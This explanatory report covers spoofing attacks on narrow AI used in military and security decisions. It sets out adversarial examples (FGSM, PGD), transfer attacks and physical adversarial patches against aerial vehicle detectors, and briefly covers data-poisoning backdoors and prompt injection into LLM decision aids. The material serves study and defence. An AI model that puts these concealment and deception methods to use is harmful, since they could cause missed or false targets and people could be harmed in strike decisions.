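# Spoofing attacks on narrow AI systems and their consequences for military and security decisions

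## Narrow AI in national security and what it means to spoof it

Narrow AI is software trained for one task or a few related tasks, such as drawing a box round each vehicle in a video or judging whether two recordings carry the same voice. Armed forces, intelligence agencies and border authorities use it largely because their sensors collect more data than their staff can examine. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites a 2022 estimate by the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the firm's imagery. Software therefore examines the data first, and people spend their time on what it flags.

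Spoofing a narrow AI system means giving it false or altered input so that it produces the output the attacker wants. An attacker can do this with paint, a transmitter or a forged document, often without touching the computer. The harm depends on the decision people base on that output.

### The systems in use in 2026

The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main software for intelligence and targeting, built by the data-analysis company Palantir. It grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project to apply machine learning to drone footage. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported that its users had doubled from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September. A Pentagon official told the conference where those figures were given that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026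 campaign against Iran. Maven is a decision-support system, meaning software that gathers, ranks or summarises information for a person who decides, in this case, what to strike and with which weapon. According to the Pentagon's AI chief, cited in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026), it has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. This saves a great deal of work but may leave fewer separate systems that could be used to catch a wrong report.

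In Ukraine, image recognition steers the weapon itself. Both sides fly AI-powered drones, as Kakissis (2026) reported in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* relays former drone operator Dmytro Zhluktenko's account of a function called target lock. The operator marks a target on the video link, and if Russian jamming then cuts the link, the software keeps following the target through the last seconds of flight. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a module for this, the TFL-1, which fits several types of drone. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, military analyst Oleksii Hetman explained that the system compares camera images with stored examples and adjusts the motors or control surfaces to fly at the match. The software's output therefore determines where the drone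 hits, and nobody can correct it once the link is lost. Another expert interviewed by UNN described an operator guiding the drone to an area, where it searches for the target on its own.

Naval commanders use ship tracking to see where a force is gathering, and coastguards use it to decide which vessel to stop. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted a Chinese firm that claimed to have located more than 100 US warships and dozens of military aircraft by cross-checking ship and flight data over a few days. In the article, nobody outside the firm confirms the number, and the firm did not answer the newspaper's questions.

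Some narrow AI systems identify people by face or voice. At a border, software compares a live photograph with the one in a passport or on a watchlist, and the similarity score helps determine whether the traveller walks through or meets an officer. Voice identification software compares a recording with stored samples. An intelligence agency can use the result to decide whose conversation it has intercepted, and so whom to follow.

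### One report, from scene to action

Suppose a surveillance drone is flying over a truck at the edge of a field. The truck and its surroundings are the scene. The drone's camera is the sensor, which turns reflected light into a stream of frames. The model is a vehicle detector, which outputs labelled boxes for each frame. Its developers trained it on pictures in which people had marked the vehicles. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reports that Maven was trained on millions of such labelled images.

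Sensor fusion then combines several sensors' reports into one estimate. The box from the video may coincide with an intercepted radio signal, or with an image from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds its picture from echoes collected along the sensor's path. According to CSIS, the version of Maven at US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. The fused result appears on a display, where Maven puts a yellow box around a potential target. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware.

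An analyst confirms or rejects the label. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, which CSIS describes, a user can then select the target, compare available aircraft or other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch its effects, all in the same interface. In a March 2026 post quoted in *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), Admiral Brad Cooper wrote, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." *Beyond Targeting* also notes that an Army corps using Maven needed only 20 people for targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. Each person on the smaller team is therefore responsible for about a hundred times as much of the work, which creates an obvious risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

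Large language models are not narrow AI, since they learn from text of every kind, but they matter here because they increasingly sit between narrow systems and the person who decides. CSIS reports that Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, has said such models can absorb thousands of detections from computer-vision systems and find patterns in them over time. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command used Anthropic's language model, Claude, through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of operations against Iran. CSIS reports that more than 1,000 targets were struck that day. The first figure counts targets nominated and the second counts targets struck, and neither shows how many nominations people rejected.

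Language models also summarise long documents and draft routine reports for headquarters staff. In *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, Kunertova (2026) expects this use to spread. A commander may then read a paragraph about the yellow boxes without looking at the boxes themselves. If the summary omits the detector's score, the commander cannot tell from it whether the detection of a truck was doubtful or certain.

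### How a score becomes an alert

Most spoofing of detectors works through the confidence score. For each object, a detector produces a box, a label such as "truck" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. It produces many more boxes than anyone wants to see. As *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) explains, the operator sets a confidence threshold, and the software keeps only the boxes that score above it. A truck that scores 0.62 becomes an alert if the threshold is 0.5, but does not appear on the display if the threshold is 0.7.

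Two errors are possible. A false negative is a real target missed, and a false positive is a target reported where there is none. With TP for the number of correct detections, FN for false negatives and FP for false positives, *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) measures them by two ratios:

- false negative rate = FN / (FN + TP), the share of real targets that the detector missed;
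- false discovery rate = FP / (FP + TP), the share of its reports that were wrong.

Suppose a detector scans footage containing 20 real trucks (the numbers are invented). At a threshold of 0.8, it reports 12 of the trucks and one hay bale. The false negative rate is 8/20, or 40 per cent, and the false discovery rate is 1/13, or about 8 per cent. At a threshold of 0.5, it reports 18 of the trucks and nine other objects, a mix of bales, sheds and shadows. It now misses only 10 per cent of the trucks, but a third of its reports are false. No threshold eliminates both errors unless every real truck scores higher than everything else in the footage.

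Tests on real images show the same trade-off between missed objects and false detections, though less clearly. *Deep Learning-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) compares two detectors on road scenes. One of them, YOLOv5, missed pedestrians at a confidence threshold of 80 per cent but found them at 50. The tests also produced a false detection of a pedestrian at 89 per cent confidence, which passed even the stricter threshold. Lowering the threshold added another false detection, at 57 per cent.

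An analyst should therefore not read a score of 0.89 as an 89 per cent chance of being right. Scores also mean different things on different detectors. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) found that the best thresholds for each class of object clustered around 0.3 for one common detector, SSD-512, and around 0.7 for another, Faster R-CNN. An analyst who trusts anything above 0.6 on both systems is applying a different standard to each.

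Researchers often summarize a detector's performance across all thresholds with one number, average precision. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) defines it as the sum of (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁)Pₙ over successive thresholds n, where *recall* (R) is the share of real targets found and *precision* (P) is the share of reports that are correct. Average precision is convenient for comparing detectors or measuring how much an attack has degraded one. However, a unit in the field runs its detector at a single threshold, where it can miss more or fewer targets than the average suggests.

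### Concealment and deception

An attacker can aim for a false negative, where the detector misses a truck that is there, or a false positive, where the opponent sees a truck, a launcher or a warship that does not exist. The first is concealment, and the second is deception in the narrower sense of the word. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, builds its scenario on this choice, though it calls concealment "stealth" and tests only that.

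An attacker can hide the truck by lowering its score from 0.62 to just under the threshold of 0.5, without making the detector label it as something else. A defender who suspects this can lower the threshold to detect the truck again, but each reduction also makes it easier for a crude dummy to be classified as a truck.

The two aims also meet different obstacles later in the process. In the RAND scenario, analysts can examine only a small part of the incoming intelligence, and they review the system's positive detections. A dummy truck must therefore fool an analyst as well as the detector, while a hidden truck only has to fool the detector, because no alert leads an analyst to check the frame. Deception can still succeed when analysts catch it, however. Zhang and colleagues point out that enough false positives will use up the analysts' time, until the defender may have to ignore the AI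 system altogether.

Some attacks make a system miss a real object and report a false one at the same time. In an essay in The Cipher Brief, a former CIA technology leader describes a hypothetical pattern on military vehicles that makes a drone's vision system classify them as civilian infrastructure. A single detection would then be both a missed target and a false civilian object.

### Where false input gets in

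An attacker can act on the chain at four places, the earliest of which is the scene. A decoy, such as an inflatable tank, is an object or signal made to be mistaken for a real target. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has computed or altered to make a model give a wrong output, usually by working out which small changes move the model's score most. An adversarial patch is a pattern computed in this way and printed or painted so that it disturbs recognition whenever it is in view. Zhang and colleagues conclude that other methods of hiding objects are often cheaper and more effective than adversarial ones.

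An attacker can also falsify the signal that reaches the sensor without changing the scene. A transmitter can send echoes of a nonexistent aircraft to a radar, or counterfeit navigation signals to a drone. The sensor works properly, but it measures a false signal and passes on the result.

An attacker can compromise a drone's detector long before takeoff through data poisoning, which means corrupting the data from which a model learns. One possible result is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, the detector might find trucks reliably in every acceptance test but miss those that carry a certain mark.

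Decision-support systems also take in documents, such as cargo manifests, intelligence reports and web pages, along with sensor data. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* notes that mixing government data with commercial and open sources makes these systems both more useful and more exposed. An opponent can plant a forged document containing false facts. If the system uses a language model, the opponent can also try prompt injection, which means placing text in a document or web page that the model follows as an instruction. INSS, an Israeli research institute, uses "data poisoning" to cover tampering with the knowledge stores a system consults as well as with training data. Keeping the term for training data is useful because a false document can be deleted, whereas a model that has learned from false data may need retraining.

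### Error, intrusion and spoofing

Detectors can fail without being attacked, so a wrong output does not prove an attack. Failures are especially likely on out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike anything in the training data and on which performance is unpredictable. For example, a detector trained only on pictures from a desert may fail to recognize a truck covered in snow.

Language models also fail without being attacked. In spring 2026, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying components for nuclear weapons. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, which relays a CNN investigation, an analyst had entered information about the cargo into a chatbot, which misidentified the material. Aircraft were already in the air when officials re-examined the report. CNN relied on four anonymous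 sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Neither account mentions anyone feeding the chatbot false information, so this was an error. If an opponent had doctored the manifest to produce the same answer, it would have been spoofing, and the analyst might have seen the same output. Kunertova notes more generally that growing complexity makes foreign interference hard to distinguish from system failure.

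Breaking into a network is also distinct from spoofing. Kunertova's list of ways to attack military AI includes stealing a model's weights (its learned numbers), disabling data relays and damaging hardware. These can expose a system or shut it down, but none of them by itself makes the system report a truck that isn't there. An intruder could alter the pixels on their way to the detector, and much academic research assumes something similar. Zhang and colleagues exclude this route from their scenario, partly because an attacker with that much access could do something more destructive. They assume that the attacker must change the physical object or the signal, which requires no access to the opponent's computers.

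Knowing the opponent's model still helps an attacker. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the target model completely. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's internals and computes the altered input on a substitute model. Zhang and colleagues expect real opponents to fall somewhere between the two. The success of an attack computed on a substitute depends on transfer, meaning whether it also works against the target model.

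## How an input is altered to fool a model

Training an image classifier and attacking one use nearly the same calculation. Developers first define a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the correct label. For a picture of a truck, the loss is small if the classifier gives the label "truck" a probability of 0.95 and large if it gives 0.05. Training software then calculates the gradient, which is the list of rates at which the loss changes as each of the model's weights increases. The software uses the gradient to shift every weight in the direction that lowers the loss.

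An attacker keeps the model's weights fixed and changes the picture. Software calculates how much the loss would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, which gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL. If the value for a pixel is positive, brightening that pixel makes the model's answer worse, and if it is negative, darkening the pixel does. This takes about as much computation as a training step on one picture, but it requires the weights, so the basic form of the attack is white-box.

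### One large step or many small ones

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this gradient into the fast gradient sign method:

x' = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original picture, y its correct label, θ the model's weights and x' the altered picture. The sign function reduces each entry of the gradient to +1 or −1, so every pixel moves by the same amount ε, in whichever direction raises the loss.

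Changing pixel values by ε = 0.007, roughly the smallest difference that an 8-bit image file can record, made GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of the time, mislabel a photograph. At ε = 0.1, a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of small pictures in ten classes such as trucks and frogs, misclassified 87 per cent of the altered pictures. It gave its wrong labels an average probability of 96.6 per cent, so an analyst who looked only at the scores would have had no reason to doubt the labels.

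The formula pushes the model away from the correct label but does not determine which wrong label it gives instead. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label computes the loss for that label and changes the input in the direction that lowers it. To hide a truck from a detector, the attacker can lower the detector's confidence score for the truck instead of the loss.

A single step works best if the gradient keeps the same direction all the way from x to x'. In a neural network it often changes, so attackers take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. This is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write as:

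xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α·sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

The step size α is smaller than ε, and if a pixel moves more than ε from its original value, the projection Π brings it back to that limit. Mądry and colleagues tried both methods on a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attacks, which classified 87.3 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly. One step cut its accuracy to 56.1 per cent, seven smaller steps to 50.0 and twenty to 45.8, although the limit on how far a pixel could move was the same in all three attacks.

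The result of the repeated attack depends little on where it starts. When Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test pictures, the final losses were similar. They therefore suspect that no other attack based on gradients would do much better. A model tested only against the one-step method may look safer than it is.

### Why tiny changes add up

A linear model shows how changes too small to notice can reverse an answer. Suppose a model computes a score

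s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

and reports a truck whenever s is above zero. The picture has 10,000 pixels with values between 0 (black) and 1 (white), every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and the score for a certain truck is +1.5.

The attacker may change each pixel by 0.02, about five of the 255 steps between black and white. The attacker darkens pixels with a positive weight and brightens those with a negative weight. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, but all 10,000 together lower it by 2.0. The score falls from +1.5 to −0.5, and the truck disappears from the report. If the model converts scores into confidence with the usual logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), the confidence drops from 0.82 to 0.38.

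Random changes of the same size barely move the score. Each pixel still contributes 0.0002, but about half the contributions raise the score and half lower it, so they largely cancel. The typical total shift grows only with the square root of the number of pixels, so here it is 0.0002 × √10,000 = 0.02, a hundredth of the attacker's effect. For random noise to move this score by 2.0, it would have to change each pixel by 2.0, twice the whole range from black to white. If each of n pixels changes by ε and the average weight size is m, the worst-case shift is εmn and the typical random shift is about εm√n. The attacker's shift is therefore about √n times as large as the random one, or 1,000 times as large for a picture with a million inputs.

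Goodfellow and colleagues applied the fast gradient sign method to a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. At ε = 0.25, a change that leaves the digits readable to people, the model's error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 per cent. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues had earlier found, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), that computed changes reduced the accuracy of digit-reading neural networks to zero, whereas far stronger random noise left it at 51 per cent. A detector that passes every test on grainy or badly compressed video can therefore still fail when the change is computed to fool it.

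### Competing explanations

Real networks are not linear, and researchers still disagree about why the method works so well on them. Szegedy and colleagues, who first reported adversarial examples for deep networks, thought of them as tiny pockets in the space of possible pictures. Ordinary test pictures would almost never land in a pocket, but nearly every picture would have one close by. This would explain how a network can score well in tests and still be easy to fool.

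Separately trained networks fail on the same altered pictures, often with the same wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this would not be explained if the errors were confined to small pockets of inputs. They also varied ε, the size of the alteration, continuously along the attack direction and found errors across broad, unbroken stretches rather than at scattered points.

Their explanation is that networks behave much like the linear model above. Engineers build them largely from linear parts because these are easier to train, and small changes then add up across thousands of inputs. The success of such a crude one-step attack supports this explanation, but it is wrong if taken strictly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined the line from a picture to its altered version and found that the two lie in different linear regions, and that the attack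 direction crosses more boundaries between regions than a random direction does. The results of Mądry and colleagues are also evidence against strict linearity, because in a truly linear model one step is already the best possible attack and nineteen more would add nothing. The way small changes add up still explains why large inputs are vulnerable, but not why a trained network has such sensitive directions.

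Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced those directions to the training data. A feature, in their sense, is any function f that turns a picture into a number, such as a measure of how furry the object looks. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they define:

- a useful feature: E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0, so that on average it correlates with the correct label;
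- a robust feature: E[min over allowed δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0, so that it still correlates after the attacker's worst small change δ.

A non-robust feature helps the model on ordinary pictures, but an attacker can reverse its effect with a change that people do not notice. Standard training rewards only correct answers, so the model learns fine, faint patterns as readily as it learns ears or wheels.

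Ilyas and colleagues tested this with a training set whose labels look wrong to any person. For example, they took a picture of a dog, computed a small change that made an ordinary network classify it as a cat, and labelled the altered picture "cat". After doing this to the whole set, they trained a new network on it and tested that network on unaltered, correctly labelled pictures. When they had picked the wrong labels at random, the new network got 63.3 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test pictures right, compared with 95.3 per cent for normal training and 10 per cent for guessing among the ten classes.

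The researchers then made the mislabelling systematic, labelling every dog "cat", for example. A network that relied on visible shapes should have called real dogs cats and scored below guessing. The new network scored 43.7 per cent, so it must have learned from the faint computed patterns, and those patterns must also occur in genuine pictures of cats. On a larger set of photographs, the network scored 87.9 per cent with the earlier, unsystematic mislabelling and 64.4 per cent with the systematic version.

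This explanation has the best experimental support. If the patterns are part of the data, collecting more pictures of the same kind will not remove the weakness. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports them in medical scans too, so they are not confined to everyday photographs.

However, the experiment establishes only one cause, and Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that there may be others. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples from which a new network could not learn anything useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls attacks that do not use non-robust features "adversarial bugs" and treats them as a separate group. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the patterns are useful in any general sense, since they may be shortcuts that help only when a network learns from labelled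 examples. Even then, a vehicle detector could still rely on them, because developers train such detectors on labelled pictures.

A newer explanation is that attacks exploit the way networks store features. A network usually represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap, which is known as superposition. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) notes that ResNet-18, a widely used classifier, derives scores for 1,000 classes from only 512 numbers. The overlap does little harm in natural pictures, because few features are active at once. An attacker can activate combinations of features that never occur naturally, so that the small interference from each one adds up in a feature the attacker has chosen.

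*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) presents evidence that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples and may be the main one, but notes that no explanation is widely accepted. This explanation may be compatible with the one based on non-robust features. One independent researcher, Elimadi, reports in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) that training against attacks makes a network drop non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to overlap.

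### Failures that nobody computed

A model can be just as confidently wrong on an input that nobody has optimized. Goodfellow and colleagues gave a CIFAR-10 network 1,000 images of random noise. The network gave some class a probability above one half for 93.4 per cent of them, and its average confidence in these answers was 84.4 per cent. The noise was out-of-distribution, and producing it required no knowledge of the network.

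Noise alone also gave no control over the network's answer. Half of the false reports were of frogs, and none were of trucks, ships or aeroplanes. When Goodfellow and colleagues added a single gradient step towards "truck", the network classified the noise as a truck every time. The same step towards "aeroplane", the hardest class, worked in about a quarter of attempts. An opponent who wants a false report of a truck must either compute such a step or use a decoy that looks like a truck.

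An opponent who only wants to confuse a model may not need an adversarial pattern. Zhang and colleagues tested three vehicle-detection models on drone footage of a Jeep in desert and scrubland. None of the models had a category for Jeeps, and one, trained on xView, a public set of overhead images, often labelled the Jeep a building even when it carried no adversarial pattern. Anyone who discovers such a gap can exploit it without calculating a gradient.

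Failures on altered and unaltered inputs may share a cause. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test pictures on which standard models do worse than models built to withstand attacks, and presents evidence that non-robust features are responsible. An investigator who suspects an attack therefore has to examine the object or signal as well as the misread frame.

### Attacking a model one cannot see

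An opponent will rarely have the weights of a military detector, so they usually have to design the attack on a substitute model they have trained or downloaded and rely on it transferring to the detector. Szegedy and colleagues found that this can work even when the two models share no training pictures.

The explanations above suggest why adversarial examples made for one network can fool another. If networks trained for the same task learn similar functions, a change to an input that misleads one should mislead another. Goodfellow and colleagues found that when a deep network and a simple linear classifier both got an adversarial example wrong, they gave the same wrong label 84.6 per cent of the time. Ilyas and colleagues attribute the similarity to shared non-robust features. When they trained five network designs on their systematically mislabelled pictures, the designs that learned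 most from the pictures were also the ones that adversarial examples from the original network fooled most often.

Attacks transfer less well between models that have learned differently. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist attacks. A seven-step attack computed on the network itself reduced its accuracy from 87.3 per cent on clean pictures to 50.0 per cent. The same attack reduced accuracy to 64.2 per cent when computed on a separately trained copy, and to 86.0 per cent when computed on a copy without the special training.

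Zhang and colleagues measured how much each piece of knowledge helps an attacker. They trained a small convolutional network, which scans a picture with small filters, to 73 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. They then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method under five assumptions about what the attacker knew.

| What the attacker knows | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 8% |
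| Architecture and training data, but not the weights | 10% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Architecture only | 15% |
| Neither architecture nor training data | 18% |

Keeping everything secret raised the target model's accuracy under attack only from 8 to 18 per cent. When Zhang and colleagues blurred the substitute model's training pictures to imitate an opponent with different sensors, accuracy was 20 per cent. They consider both 8 and 18 per cent low enough to disrupt operations. They still advise the defender to protect its training data and design, mainly because an attacker without them must collect and label its own pictures. That could be the hardest part of the attack for military targets seen through military sensors.

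The test gives little indication of how much accuracy a fielded system would lose. CIFAR-10 pictures measure only 32 by 32 pixels, and the target was a weak model that already misclassified 27 per cent of clean pictures, whereas the ordinary network of Ilyas and colleagues misclassified fewer than 5 per cent. The attack altered every pixel in the file, which Zhang and colleagues rule out in their own military scenario. The attacker's guess about the architecture was also wrong but close. In the test where the attacker knew only the training data, the substitute was another convolutional network, with 32 hidden layers instead of 64. Zhang and colleagues warn that results will vary from case to case and recommend that the Pentagon repeat the measurement on its production models.

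Recent work shows substantial transfer between much more capable and less similar models. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) used ResNet-50, a convolutional network, to compute altered pictures, then tested them on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which divides a picture into tiles and learns how they relate. The attack succeeded on 71.3 per cent of pictures, nearly 22 points more than the best earlier method. Its average success rate across four transformer models was 86.5 per cent. It improved on earlier methods by searching for changes within a generative image model's internal representation. A defender who switches to a different architecture therefore gains some protection, but less than the older attacks suggested. *Vision Transformers* (2025) found that adversarial patches developed against convolutional detectors can also disturb transformer classifiers, which are used for border control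 and surveillance.

High transfer rates can also result from a lucky choice of substitute model. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) achieved high success just by choosing a different substitute under the usual test rules, and concludes that those rules can overstate real transferability. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) reviewed more than a hundred attacks and found that researchers had no standard way to compare them.

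*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) uses a stricter rule for software that spots manipulated images. It counts only pictures that the target classified correctly before the attack, and in its hardest setting the attacker may not use a substitute with the same backbone as the target, meaning the large network that extracts features from the picture. The attacker may still share some of the target's training data, because developers often mix public and private collections. If a military developer adapts a freely available backbone, an opponent can download the same one, and keeping the rest of the training data secret then offers less protection. The opponent still cannot see the target's output, so it has no direct way to tell which altered picture worked.

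## Paint, patches and decoys against cameras

The attacks described so far edit an image file. Someone who wants to hide a truck from a drone has to change the truck or the ground around it, and the change must still work after printing, in sunlight, in motion and at a distance. Researchers usually use an adversarial patch for this, which covers only one area, such as a sheet on the roof, but can contain any colours, however conspicuous.

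Patches work well when pasted into stored images. Researchers disagree about how well patches work on real vehicles seen from the air, and the few tests with printed patches seem to conflict.

### Computing a pattern for the real world

A patch computed against a single photograph fits that photograph's angle, distance and light. To make a patch work more widely, attackers optimize its average effect over many conditions, a method called expectation over transformation. At each step, software picks a training image, pastes the patch onto the vehicle and randomly rotates, rescales, shifts or brightens it. It then uses the gradient to adjust the patch slightly. After thousands of steps, the pattern consists mainly of features that help under most of these conditions.

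Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, write the goal as:

δ* = arg min over δ of E[L_atk(x′(δ, θ)) + Σ wⱼLⱼ(δ)]

Here δ is the patch, θ is the viewing geometry and x′ is the image with the patch in it. L_atk is large when the model still recognises the vehicle. E is the average over images and simulated differences in ink, paper and lighting. Lⱼ are penalties, weighted by wⱼ, that keep the pattern realistic.

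One common penalty, the non-printability score, rises as the patch's colours move away from those a printer can produce. Another, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so discourages fine speckle. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, use both:

L(P) = max(S) + 0.01·NPS(P) + 2.5·TV(P)

P is the patch, and max(S) is the detector's highest objectness score, its confidence that a box contains any object. Woo and Lee also varied the weight on total variation, the smoothness penalty. Some smoothing strengthens the attack even before anyone prints the patch. On stored images, a patch made with no penalty lowered the detector's scores by an average of 33 per cent, while a weight of 1 gave a reduction of 81 per cent. With a weight of 40, the reduction was 47 per cent, because the pattern had become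 almost a single colour.

Printing also limits a patch's colours. Shrestha and colleagues printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it and found that the average colour was 46 per cent less vivid than requested. As they note, researchers generally treat such a limit as a handicap for the attacker, and a patch restricted to these duller colours was weaker against two of four detectors. However, it was stronger against three of six standard segmentation models, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes. Tests with eleven further patches ruled out dullness and the number of colours as the explanation, and the cause remains unknown.

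Requiring a patch to work on every vehicle and from every height weakens it much more than requiring it to be printable. Shrestha and colleagues computed printable patches for individual images, and these made a segmentation model miss 26.2 per cent of the vehicle's pixels outside the patch. A printable patch designed for all vehicles and heights made the model miss only 3.0 per cent, or 6.5 per cent without the printing limits. This general-purpose patch mostly hides what it covers, much as a tarpaulin would.

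Woo and Lee found a similar loss of effectiveness when they added simulated fog, rain and snow to the training images. The average score reduction from a roof patch fell from 73 to 54 per cent, and the patch also did worse on test images that contained such weather. Measured by average precision, the patch appeared to do slightly better, so the result depends partly on the metric.

### Why the pattern fades with altitude

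A camera can't record detail smaller than its pixels. Shrestha and colleagues express this limit as:

ρ = Rg/s

R is the number of pattern cells, or texels, along one side of the patch, and s is the length of that side in metres. The ground sample distance, g, is the width of ground that one image pixel covers. The result, ρ, is the number of texels that fall within one pixel in each direction.

For a 2 m patch with 256 texels on each side and a camera that records 0.056 m per pixel, ρ = 256 × 0.056 / 2 = 7.17. Each pixel therefore averages about 51 texels, and the detector receives the 256 by 256 pattern as about 36 by 36 pixels. Shrestha and colleagues blur the pattern accordingly while they compute it, so that the attack doesn't rely on detail the camera will lose.

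If the camera looks straight down, g is proportional to altitude. The simulated camera in their study reaches 0.056 m per pixel at about 40 m. At 80 m, ρ doubles to 14.3 and the patch is only 18 pixels wide. Printing a finer pattern doesn't help, because the patch spans s/g pixels whatever the value of R. To get more pixels across the patch, the attacker has to make it larger or rely on the opponent flying lower or using a sharper camera.

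The simulated success rates fell steeply with height. Against one segmentation model that the attackers knew completely, the patch succeeded in 69.1 per cent of near-vertical views from 19 to 30 m. The rate was 18.2 per cent from 30 to 40 m, 6.7 per cent from 40 to 50 m and 3.6 per cent from 50 to 63 m. Each range contained only 55 to 68 usable images, but the decline is too large to be due to chance. The patch succeeded if the model's outline of the vehicle was too far from the true outline to count as a match, so the model could still detect part of the vehicle.

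Across all heights, the success rate also depended on viewing angle, falling from 28.9 per cent when the camera was within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees, where a flat patch on a roof appears as a thin sliver. Time of day made much less difference.

### Tests with printed patches

The RAND researchers tested their patches on a Jeep in the California desert. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the technical details. A drone filmed 22 video sequences, mostly from 400 ft (122 m), as the Jeep drove around the site. The team fixed patches to the Jeep and laid others along its route. The main patches were 4 ft (1.2 m) squares of matte paper. The team used them to attack versions of the Faster R-CNN detector trained on images from satellites, aircraft or low-flying drones.

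On stored images, the larger patch cut average precision, the usual measure of a detector's performance, from 0.45 to 0.00 on the model trained on aircraft images and from 0.71 to 0.02 on the one trained on drone images. But the second model's average recall fell only from 0.77 to 0.73, because the correct box was usually still among the 100 boxes counted for each image, along with many false ones. Even the digital patch was therefore much better at creating false detections on that model than at removing the real one.

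Outdoors, Zhang and colleagues found that patches could disrupt the detectors from a height of about 100 ft (30 m), where two models split the Jeep into two objects. Above that height, the camera could no longer distinguish the pattern and the effect stopped. Hartnett and colleagues, however, report finding no frame in which a patch worked as intended. The two accounts are compatible if splitting the Jeep doesn't count as success. It shouldn't count as concealment, because the detector still registers an object there.

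Hartnett and colleagues suspect that scale caused the problem. In one example on a stored image, shrinking either the patch or its background to 89.5 per cent of its original size removed the effect entirely. The printing was probably not the cause, because the detectors still reported many objects that weren't there when the team photographed the printed patches close up with a phone. Digital patches also worked when the team pasted them into the desert footage.

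This explanation also makes the test weaker evidence about a well-prepared attacker. The smaller patch for the satellite-trained model was 160 pixels wide, which at the model's resolution of 0.3 m per pixel corresponded to an object 48 m across, but the team printed it about 40 times smaller. They used random transformations for only one patch, and those resized it only to between half and twice its original size. An opponent who knew roughly how high the drone would fly could prepare much better. Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't explore the possible settings systematically and that none of their detectors was state of the art.

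Woo and Lee sized their patches to fit a car. They put a printed sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 m on the roof, or laid strips 3.2 m long and 0.2 m wide around the vehicle. They filmed three cars, some of them moving, from about 40 m above a side street and from a drone about 60 m above a car park, collecting 7,351 frames. They attacked YOLOv3, an older detector whose weights they knew.

| Placement | Average score reduction on stored images, computed patch | Same, random pattern | Score with printed patch, as a share of the score without it |
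|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 73% | 29% | 0.20–0.34 in the street; 0.21–0.75 in the car park |
| Three strips around the car | 86% | 21% | 0.43 and 0.75 in the street |
| Two strips beside the car | 67% | 16% | No printed result |

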